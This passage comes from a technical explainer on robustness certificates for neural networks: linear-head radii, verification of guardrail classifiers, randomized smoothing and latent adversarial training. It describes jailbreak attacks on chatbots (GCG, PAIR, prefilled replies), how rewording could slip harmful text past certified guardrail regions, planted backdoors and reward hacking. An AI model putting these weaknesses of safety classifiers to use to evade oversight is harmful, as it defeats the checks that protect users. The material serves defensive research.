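All the certified circuits passed, as they must by construction. Finding circuits with zeros or averages took less than a second and gave circuits of similar sizes, but about half or more of these failed in most of the comparisons. The percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 2–12% for three of the tasks but 31% for the network that recognizes objects and animals. That network's certified circuits also kept 91% of its filters, so they do little to narrow down which parts matter.

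The results depend strongly on how far z may vary. On handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by 0.005, 87% of zero-patched circuits passed and certified circuits needed 11.3 of the 31 neurons. When each pixel could change by 0.05, 1.2% passed and certified circuits needed 23.2 neurons.

The guarantee covers only reachable activations near those for x, so it doesn't extend to steering or hardware faults. The networks are also tiny compared with language models. The one for handwritten digits has 10,479 parameters. Hadad and colleagues write that verifiers now routinely handle moderately large convolutional networks, but that transformers remain a major challenge.

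## Exact certificates at the last layer

Most classifiers and language models end in a linear head. It multiplies each entry of the final activation vector a by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w · a + b

Suppose a classifier answers "harmful" if s is positive and "harmless" if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes s by w · δ. The size of this change is at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches that limit when δ points along w or directly against it. The certified radius is therefore

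|w · a + b| / ‖w‖

With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and a = (2, 1), the score is 2 and the radius is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The nearest point where the score reaches zero is (1.2, 1.4), at exactly that distance. If the budget limits each entry separately, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the length of w in the denominator, and the radius is 2/3.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used this formula to attack deep image classifiers. Its algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In a deep network, the length of the resulting perturbation is only an upper bound on the true radius. With a linear head, the first step is the shortest one that reaches the boundary, so its length equals the certified radius.

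With several possible answers, each rival's distance is its gap in score from the winner divided by the length of the difference between their weights, and the radius is the smallest of these distances. The closest rival is not always the runner-up. A rival 2 points behind is at a distance of 2 if the weight difference has length 1, while a rival 3 points behind is at a distance of 1 if that length is 3. A language model scores every token this way, so certifying its next token takes one division per rival token. The perturbed activations must come after any final normalization step, because normalization is not linear.

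### Last-layer radii that are not certificates

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a language model's last activation can move before its next-token probabilities change by more than a tolerance ε. The conversion from scores to probabilities is nonlinear, so the estimate relies on gradients. The radius is ε divided by the overall size of the gradients of all the probabilities.

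This radius can be too large when the model is confident. Suppose there are two tokens whose weight vectors are a distance of 1 apart, and the first has a probability of 99%. The scores differ by about 4.6, so a perturbation of length 4.6 can produce a tie, but the gradient formula with ε = 0.1 gives a radius of 7.1. A larger gap between the top two scores makes the top token harder to displace, yet the measure was negatively correlated with this gap (−0.40) on 309 varied prompts. The measure describes how sensitive the probabilities are to tiny changes, and does not certify the choice of token.

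*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) identifies an error in another last-layer formula, which was based on how slowly the model's loss rises as the head's weights change. The formula left out the slope of the loss at the point being certified. In a one-dimensional counterexample, it certified that the loss would rise by at most 0.0001 within a radius of 0.03, but moving the activation from 1 to 0.99 raised the loss by 0.0023.

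### The lowest score in a box

A box allows each activation a_i to lie anywhere between l_i and u_i. Each term w_i a_i depends on only one entry, so we can minimize the terms separately and add them up:

lowest s = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

For the head above and the box [1, 2] × [0, 1.5], the lowest score is 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, at the corner (1, 1.5). The classifier classifies that point as harmless, so the whole box cannot be certified as harmful. But the points with negative scores fill only a triangle at that corner, which is 1/24 of the box's area.

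Unlike in the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, every combination of values can occur here, so the bound is exact.

### Verifying guardrail classifiers

*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies the box formula to guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content. The researchers trained three, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has a linear head that takes a single token's final activation as input, followed by a sigmoid that turns the score s into a number between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if this number is above a threshold. Because the sigmoid always rises with s, the lowest s gives the lowest output, and the check stays exact. A score of −0.5 becomes 0.378, so the box in the example would fail at a threshold of 0.5 but pass at 0.37.

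No simple formula describes the set of harmful texts, so the researchers built their regions from examples. They ran 10,000 toxic texts from the ToxiGen dataset through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting activations. To make the box tighter, they first rotated the axes to match the directions in which the activations vary most. Rotating w in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so this step adds no error. They also tried clustering the activations and drawing a box around each cluster.

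Their third method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, which combines one or more bell-shaped distributions fitted to the activations. A linear score of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the share of the distribution above the threshold. Suppose the activations in the example centre on (1.5, 0.75), with independent standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.375. The score has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.625, so it is positive with probability 97.7%, even though the box fails.

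The researchers tested two thresholds, both chosen using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between correct flags and false alarms. The pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Harmful test texts flagged at that threshold | 85% | 100% | 86% |
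| Gaussian coverage at that threshold | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Harmless test texts flagged at that threshold | 83% | 3% | 59% |
| Gaussian coverage at that threshold | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Any box configuration certified | No | No | No |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.070 |

### Why the boxes failed

The single boxes failed because each classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 harmful texts a score far below both thresholds (last row of the table), and a box around all the texts includes that one. The researchers cite these texts as evidence that the failures are not artefacts of the boxes' shape. The errors are real, but running the classifier on the same texts would have revealed them without a proof.

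A box could also fail without any such error. In a box with 4,096 equally wide and equally weighted dimensions, the worst corner scores about 111 standard deviations below the average for points spread evenly through the box. Probably no text produces an activation there, since prompts reach only isolated points in activation space, as Mishra and colleagues argue. This is a likelier reason that the guardrail researchers cannot turn a failing point back into text than the one they give, which is that one vector compresses the whole prompt. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that in models like GPT-2 and Llama, an activation produced by a prompt almost surely identifies that prompt.

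Some boxes also contain harmless texts. The researchers built GPT-2's single box from 9,900 harmful texts. It contained 83% of the 100 held-out harmful texts, but its precision was only 56%. To pass, the classifier would have to flag every harmless text in the box, so a more accurate classifier would fail too.

Llama had the opposite problem. Its box had a precision of 89% but captured only 23% of the held-out harmful texts. Using several boxes raised this to 28% at best, so even a successful certificate would have covered only a small part of these texts. The researchers conclude that Llama spreads harmful content across a wide region, but the number of dimensions could explain much of the low capture rate. A new text is outside the box if even one entry falls outside the range seen in the 9,900 examples, which has a probability of about 2 in 9,901 for any given entry. If the entries were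 independent, a box with 768 dimensions, as in the standard GPT-2, would capture 86% of new texts, and one with 4,096 would capture 44%.

Smaller boxes are easier to certify but capture even fewer new texts. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off with the same kind of rotated box. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognize medical queries and questions about whether the speaker is a robot. These classifiers have a hidden layer, so the researchers needed a general verifier rather than the box formula. They altered the original sentences, for example by adding typos or reordering words, and counted how many new versions fell inside the boxes.

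| Region | Robot questions: boxes certified | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical queries: boxes certified | Medical queries: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| A box of ±0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| A box of ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

Boxes that enclose a sentence and altered versions of it did better on both measures. A verification rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how many new sentences the certified regions contain.

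The Gaussian figures avoid the problem of extreme corners, but they depend on how well the Gaussians fit. BERT flagged 86% of the harmful test texts at its optimal threshold, while its fitted Gaussian gives 55%. Either the Gaussian fits poorly or the 100 test texts are unrepresentative, and counting how many of the 10,000 texts BERT flags would help show which. For Llama, the researchers left out the correlations between entries because they had too few examples to fit them. BERT's 100% at the pessimistic threshold is rounded, since at least one of the texts used to fit the Gaussian scores below that threshold. At the same threshold, BERT flags 59% of harmless texts.

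### A radius for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, usually with a linear head. In one common method, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward for each is compared with the group's average. The difference is called the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If h_j is the reward model's last activation for answer j and h̄ is the group's average activation, the advantage is

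A_j = w · (h_j − h̄)

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model would have to change before the sign of A_j flips. The distance formula gives two radii:

- for changes to the head's weights: |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖
- for changes to the activations: |A_j| / ‖w‖

Ono and colleagues use the radius for weights, so their guarantee does not cover latent perturbations. Suppose w = (2, −1), and h_j − h̄ is (1, 0) for one answer and (3, 4) for another. Both answers have an advantage of 2 and an activation radius of 0.89. But the weight radius is 2 for the first answer and only 0.4 for the second, which lies further from the group's average. The researchers want such outliers to count for less because a language model may earn high rewards on them by exploiting the reward model's errors.

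The activation radius is exact if the budget limits the change in h_j − h̄. If an adversary can separately perturb the activations of all eight answers in a group, it can push h_j one way and the other seven the opposite way. The difference can then move by 1.75 times the per-answer budget, so the certified radius shrinks by that factor.

To test the weight radius outside its assumptions, Ono and colleagues generated eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and added random noise to the reward model. The radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under noise in all the model's parameters, and 0.67 with how often it stayed the same under noise in the vectors that represent the input tokens. Answers with larger radii were also more likely to have the same sign under a larger reward model.

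These correlations are fairly strong, but the size of the advantage alone may explain part of them, because a large advantage is harder to reverse under any noise. Tests with random noise are also weak evidence about the worst case. Ono and colleagues prove that, to first order, the radius for changes to all parameters is never larger than the radius for the head. The head radius can therefore be useful for ranking answers and still overstate how much the parameters can change before each answer changes.

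They also used the radius to reduce the influence of fragile answers during training. For a Pythia model with one billion parameters, this raised the share of summaries judged better than a human-written reference from 21% to 60%. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share was 66% with the change and 67% without it.

### Everything before the last layer

A certificate for the head covers only perturbations of the final activation. Extending it to an earlier point means dividing the radius by the Lipschitz constant L of the layers in between. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* does this for the input, where a radius of ρ becomes ρ/L. For a transformer, ρ/L may be close to zero.

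If the earlier part of the model is linear too, the input radius can be computed exactly. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) considers a model that multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies a head with weights u. The two steps combine into a single linear head with weights Wᵀu, so the distance formula applies directly to the input.

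In a guardrail classifier, the earlier layers determine whether a harmful text's activation falls in a certified region. The regions in *Beyond Red-Teaming* come only from toxic texts, so other kinds of harm, such as help with weapons or self-harm, have no regions. Even if every box had passed, an attacker could reword a toxic text until its activation fell outside all of them. The certificates would still be valid, but they would not guarantee that the classifier flags the new text.

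## Certificates from adding random noise to activations

Multiplying Lipschitz constants through a few dozen transformer layers leaves almost no certified radius. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the model. The operator adds random noise to the activations h(x) many times, runs g on each noisy copy instead of once on h(x), and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation may flip the answer on some copies, but it can change each answer's share of the vote by only a limited amount.

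Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far. They added noise to images, but their theorem assumes nothing about the function that receives the noise, so it also holds for the back part of a model. At an inner layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the front part once to get h(x).
2. Draw a noise vector whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, add it to h(x) and run g. Repeat this about 100 times and call the most common answer A.
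3. Run g on a much larger set of fresh noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
4. From that count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A.
5. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

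### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies form a cloud around h(x), and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. If g answers A on 99% of the original cloud, it may answer something else on the remaining 1%. The worst place for that 1% is as far out as possible in the direction of δ, behind a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, because the moving cloud then runs straight into it. The probability of A after the perturbation is therefore at least

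Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a perturbation of length 1, the lower limit is Φ(0.33), or 63%. At a length of 1.16 it falls to 50%, and another answer could win the vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also gives the upper limit, which has a plus sign in place of the minus.

A linear head has this kind of flat boundary. The activation in the earlier example lay 0.89 from the boundary, so with σ = 0.5 the head gives the same answer on 96.3% of noisy copies, and the formula returns a radius of 0.89. For other functions the true radius may be larger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger one.

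Brau and colleagues restate the result as an upper bound of 1/σ on the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹ applied to the averaged model's probability. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 2 however many layers g has, whereas multiplying the constants of the 32 layers in the earlier example gave 431,000. The bound also holds when g includes attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. More layers can still reduce the radius if they make the answer more sensitive to noise, which lowers p.

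### How much noise the model has to tolerate

A Gaussian noise vector with d entries has a length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.5 and 4,096 entries, that is 32, so the model has to give the same answer under noise about 28 times as long as the certified perturbation, which has length 1.16. The noise's component in any single direction is typically only about 0.5, so a perturbation of length 1.16 is a serious threat even though it is much shorter than the noise.

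The certified radius, as a fraction of the activation's length, is the relative size of the noise times Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. GPT-2's output changed fastest when activations were perturbed in random directions by about 46% of their typical length. Noise of that size would certify a radius of less than 4% of that length, even if p were still 0.99.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. The table shows how the guarantee affected accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, it gives results for the best noise level they tried.

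| Certified radius | Correct without a perturbation | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii apply to pixels, so the numbers don't carry over to activations. But an operator who smooths at an inner layer faces the same trade-off.

### What the certificate proves

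The guarantee applies to the averaged model. If an operator certifies a model this way and then runs g once without noise, the guarantee does not cover that run.

It also holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can compute the true probability of A exactly. At 99.9% confidence, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that unlucky sampling produces a radius that is too large. This limits the radius even if every noisy copy gives the same answer:

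| Noisy copies, all answering A | Lower bound p at 99.9% confidence | Certified radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

If the network outputs A for 990 of 1,000 noisy copies, the lower bound is about 0.976 and the radius is 0.99 instead of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Smoothing at an inner layer takes less computation, since only the layers after the noise have to run repeatedly.

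Answering needs fewer copies than certifying, but using fewer may let an attacker make the model abstain. A perturbation of length 1.1, just inside the radius of 1.16, could reduce the share of copies answering A to 55%. The certificate rules out a wrong majority within the radius, but with 100 copies the operator couldn't reliably tell 55% from a tie, so the model would often abstain.

The budget applies only at the layer where the operator adds the noise, and R limits the combined length of the perturbation over all token positions with noise.

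### Noise inside the network as a defence for inputs

Adding noise at inner layers predates Cohen's theorem. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced PixelDP, which adds noise inside an image classifier to certify robustness to changes in its input. This requires a bound on how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the image, and it requires that no skip connection carries the change around the noise. In a transformer, noise added only to one layer's update would violate the second condition, because the residual stream bypasses that layer. Certifying against a perturbation added to the activations at the same point as the noise requires neither condition.

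Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, tried adding noise in two places. The first was just after the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns squares of an image into vectors. They rescaled this layer after every training step so that it could not increase the distance between inputs, which meant that any guarantee for its output also applied to pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 92.9% without noise to 84.8% with a standard deviation of about 0.08, 70.2% at 0.25 and 43.0% at 0.76.

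When Yan and colleagues moved the noise to just after the first attention block, accuracy on pictures of house numbers stayed at its noise-free level however much noise they added. They conclude that training absorbed the noise. They could not certify robustness to pixel changes because they had no bound on how much the earlier layers could increase the distance between inputs. Training could absorb noise by enlarging the activations until the noise is negligible by comparison. A certificate for the activations would then be valid but nearly useless, because its radius would be tiny relative to them.

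### Replies of many tokens

The theorem applies to functions that return one of a few classes, but a chatbot returns text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. Copies of the model with different noise may word the same refusal in many ways, so no single reply is likely to have a probability above one half.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the replies into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands a robot accepts, or groups of replies with the same meaning. With the harmful and harmless classes, p becomes a lower bound on the probability that the second model labels a noisy copy's reply harmless. The method adds noise only to the image that accompanies a text prompt, so its certificates cover only changes to the image. Sorting replies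 into classes would also work for noise at an inner layer.

Such a certificate guarantees only that most replies generated with noise stay harmless. Near the edge of the certified radius, almost half of them could be harmful, so the operator has to show the user a reply from the majority class.

The judge also makes mistakes. If it mislabels a share e of both kinds of reply, and q is the probability that it calls a reply harmless, the true probability is

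p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that using q in place of p is safe whenever e is below one half, but this depends on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose half of the replies are harmful, and the judge passes 20% of the harmful replies as harmless but never flags a harmless one. Then q is 0.6, and with σ = 0.5 the formula certifies a radius of 0.13, even though only half of the replies are harmless. The certificate would still be correct about the judge's verdict, but not about whether the replies are actually harmless.

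The method was tested on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images, using harmful requests accompanied by a picture. On average, using 100 noisy copies gave a radius about half as large as using 10,000. Certifying with 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds. One of the four plotted requests could not be certified because the model mostly complied with it even without an attack.

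Steering that continues throughout a reply would quickly exceed a latent certificate's radius. An operator could add fresh noise at every token and treat the whole reply as a function of all that noise, which the theorem allows if the perturbations are fixed in advance. But adding the same vector at 200 tokens produces a total perturbation 14 times as long as the vector, so a radius of 1.16 would cover a steering vector no longer than 0.08. Adding it at nine layers as well would reduce this limit to 0.03, and the model would have to tolerate noise at all nine. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that certifying token-by-token generation remains difficult and that current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on internal representations.

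### Smoothing the features instead of the answer

*Feature-Space Smoothing* works in the opposite direction from a latent certificate: it perturbs the image and bounds the change in the features, meaning the output of an image encoder. The method replaces the encoder's feature vector with the average of its feature vectors over many noisy copies of the image. It measures the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let S be (1 + c)/2, where c is the average similarity between the features of a noisy copy and those of the clean image. For any change to the image of length at most ε, the similarity between the averaged features of the altered image and the original features of the clean one is at least

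2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. The proof reuses the argument about the moving cloud. S is an average over noise of a number between 0 and 1, so shifting the image can lower it only as far as the Φ formula allows.

With σ = 1, the bound becomes 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε) − 1. If S = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.64 and the bound is 2Φ(1.14) − 1, or about 0.75. The features can therefore turn by at most about 42°. With σ = 0.5 and the same S and ε, the bound is 0.48.

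Ordinary encoders have low values of S because noise changes their features too much. The method therefore adds a small network before the encoder to remove noise and another after it to correct the features, leaving the encoder unchanged. The tests used three encoders and 2,500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives results for σ = 0.5. An image counts as protected if the similarity stays above 0.5.

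| Encoder | Average certified radius without the added networks | With them | Images certified at ε = 0.5 | Images protected under attack at ε = 0.5 | Under attack at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% | 45.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 92.2% | 5.0% |

The last three columns are for encoders with the added networks. Without these networks, the method certified no images at ε = 0.5. The attack was a serious test because it followed gradients through the whole protected encoder. Yet at ε = 0.5 it failed on many more images than the method could certify, so either the bound is loose or a better attack exists. The layers after the encoder would still need their own certificate.

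### Smoothing the embeddings of a text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for a discrete token. The earliest point in a language model where an operator can add such noise is the embedding step, which turns each token into a vector. If swapping one word for a synonym moves its embedding by 0.4, swapping eight words moves the text's combined embedding by 0.4 × √8 ≈ 1.13, just inside a certified radius of 1.16.

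Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, built certificates for text classifiers from this idea. They use a different kind of noise for each way of editing a text:

- For inserted words, Gaussian noise on the embeddings.
- For synonyms, noise that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones.
- For deleted words, randomly setting whole embeddings to zero.
- For reordered words, random shuffling.

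Earlier smoothing methods for text certified only synonym swaps. On three datasets of news articles and reviews, with two older kinds of classifier (LSTM and BERT), the average certified accuracy was 81.7%. When the noise is Gaussian, the underlying guarantee also covers embeddings that don't correspond to any word, so it is a latent certificate at the first layer. The guarantee applies to a single predicted label, not to generated replies. A more recent method, *CluCERT* (2025), masks random words and replaces them with similar ones instead of adding noise to the embeddings.

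*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses embedding noise to defend chatbots against jailbreaks. Its method, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's prompt, has the model predict the next token from each, and outputs the most common prediction. After 20 tokens it switches to the original prompt, on the theory that a reply that begins as a refusal will continue as one.

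They tested RESTA on Vicuna-13B against prompts from two published attacks. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request, and PAIR has another model write persuasive prompts. The last two columns show how well the model handles ordinary requests. SmoothLLM is an earlier defence that changes random characters in the prompt.

| Defence | GCG attack success | PAIR attack success | Win rate on general requests | Instructions followed |
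|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

RESTA beats SmoothLLM in every column, but it is an empirical defence, and the attack prompts came from an existing collection, so they had not been optimized against it. This configuration also couldn't support a useful certificate. Even if all ten copies agree on a token, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. The noise used in the table only changes each embedding's length, so it can't mask a perturbation in any direction other than the embedding's own. From the 21st token onward, the model processes the attacker's prompt without noise.

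### Smoothing and concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then chooses a class from those concepts alone. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues used randomized smoothing to test whether this makes a classifier more robust than a standard one. The "latent space" in which they certify perturbations belongs to a separate image generator. They add noise to the code from which the generator produces an image, or flip concepts inside the generator, and then give the finished image to both classifiers. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) had already smoothed a classifier through a generator in this way. A latent certificate for the bottleneck would require adding noise to the concept scores that the classifier computes.

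On pictures of 200 bird species, the standard classifier generally had higher accuracy and larger certified radii than the bottleneck model when noise was added to the generator's code, especially at high noise levels. For flipped concepts, the bottleneck model's certified radius was similar or smaller. On an easier task with ten classes, both models classified every picture correctly under noise in the code and had almost identical radii. The radii are not perfectly comparable, because each average covers only the pictures that the model classified correctly without abstaining, and these can differ between the two models.

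The models ranked differently under gradient-based attacks on the bird pictures. The bottleneck model withstood attacks on the generator's code better than the standard classifier but was worse against attacks on the concepts.

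## Training against perturbed activations

A developer can also use latent adversarial training (LAT) to make a model withstand the most damaging activation perturbations that an optimizer can find within a size limit. The trained model runs normally, without the added noise and voting of randomized smoothing, but its robustness is not proven.

Casper and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

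Here θ stands for the weights of both h and g. The loss ℓ is high when the model gives a low probability to the desired output yᵢ. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run h on a batch of inputs to get their activations.
2. Run g on the activations plus δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Repeat this several times.
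3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Update the weights on ordinary data without a perturbation, to preserve normal behaviour. Some versions leave this step out.

Step 2 is called projected gradient descent. If the budget is 2.5 and a step takes δ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the projection scales δ back to (1.5, 2).

The linear head from the earlier example has weights (2, −1) and gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 2. If the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score, it starts at 0.13. With ε = 0.5, the worst δ points in the opposite direction to the weights and lowers the score by 0.5 × √5, or 1.12. The score is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.35. Training on the perturbed activation raises its score, which usually also moves the original activation further from the decision boundary.

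But training changes h as well as g, so it could also lower the loss by enlarging the activations until a perturbation of length ε has little effect. The perturbation budget can instead be a fixed fraction of the activations' length, as Casper and colleagues set it when they compared layers.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first used latent adversarial training (LAT) on image classifiers. Casper and colleagues trace it to 2018, when Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, and cite several smaller studies from 2019 to 2023. The researchers in these studies mostly wanted classifiers to withstand small changes to pixels without losing accuracy on unaltered images, and wanted to achieve this with little compute. Casper and colleagues also credit posts from 2019 to 2022 by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn that discussed the idea as a way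 to make AI systems safer.

In language models, embedding-space adversarial training follows the same four steps, but h only looks up each token's vector. Researchers began training text classifiers this way in about 2019 and later applied the method to chatbots. It takes much less compute than searching for harmful prompts token by token, because the optimizer can follow a gradient instead of trying replacement tokens.

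### Training for failures nobody foresaw

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in three kinds of model. They then trained each model further on clean data and compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random latent perturbations. In the text experiments, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings rather than the text itself, so those experiments compare perturbations at two depths within the model.

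They varied the budget and plotted each model's performance on normal data against its robustness. The area under the best trade-offs summarizes each method:

- **Images.** On ImageNet, with 18 types of attack absent from training, LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature.
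- **Text classification.** On a task of spotting descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for backdoors.
- **Text generation.** With Llama-2-7B-chat, the result for backdoors depended on the training data. LAT removed them better with one dataset and embedding-space training did better with another, even though the eight backdoors were the same.

With some settings, each of the three methods entrenched the language model's backdoors further. Ordinary adversarial training also tended to make the image classifier more vulnerable to attacks it had not been trained on.

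The researchers tried perturbing several layers and chose one based on accuracy and robustness. For text classification, they compared layers using the same human-written attacks as in the main test. A developer facing unforeseen failures would have no such test for choosing a layer, so the reported advantage may be somewhat overstated.

Resistance to latent perturbations was not their goal, and none of their robustness tests perturbed the activations, so their results don't show how well the trained models would withstand steering or an attacker with access to the models' internals.

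### Targeted training

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, in which the optimizer tries to make the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which it tries to produce a particular bad output. For each harmful request, they had a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The optimizer minimizes

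−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

and the model's training minimizes the same expression with c and r exchanged. Both probabilities are computed with the perturbation in place.

Suppose one perturbation turns a refusal into gibberish, with P(c) = 0.1 and P(r) = 0.01, while another produces the harmful reply, with P(c) = 0.1 and P(r) = 0.8. Minimizing P(c) alone favors neither. The targeted loss is 4.7 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so minimizing it favors the second, and the model is trained against the failure the developer cares about. In tests on Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT reduced general performance less than targeted LAT did. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against two.

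To preserve the model's normal behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues either alternated adversarial updates with training on ordinary conversations or penalized changes in the model's predictions on such conversations. The penalty generally worked better.

The experiments started from refusal training, which teaches the model, without any perturbation, to prefer refusals over harmful replies. The last column of the table shows the results of adding both embedding-space training and LAT. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

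| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training | With embedding-space training and LAT added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: harmful request alone | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success: reply begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success: AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: GCG (token search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
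| Attack success: many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The extra training cut GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9% and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points. It required about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone. The last column gives results for two methods added at once, so it can't show how much either contributed.

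A comparison on Llama-2-7B does include a model with refusal and embedding-space training but no LAT. That combination alone cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9%, so most of the reduction came without LAT. Adding LAT still seems to help. It gave the best average robustness and improved two of the three measures of general ability, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586.

The differences between columns are more informative than the success rates, because another model graded the replies, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks it labelled successful were false positives. With a different grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%. All the attacks changed the text, so these tests don't measure latent robustness either.

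### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

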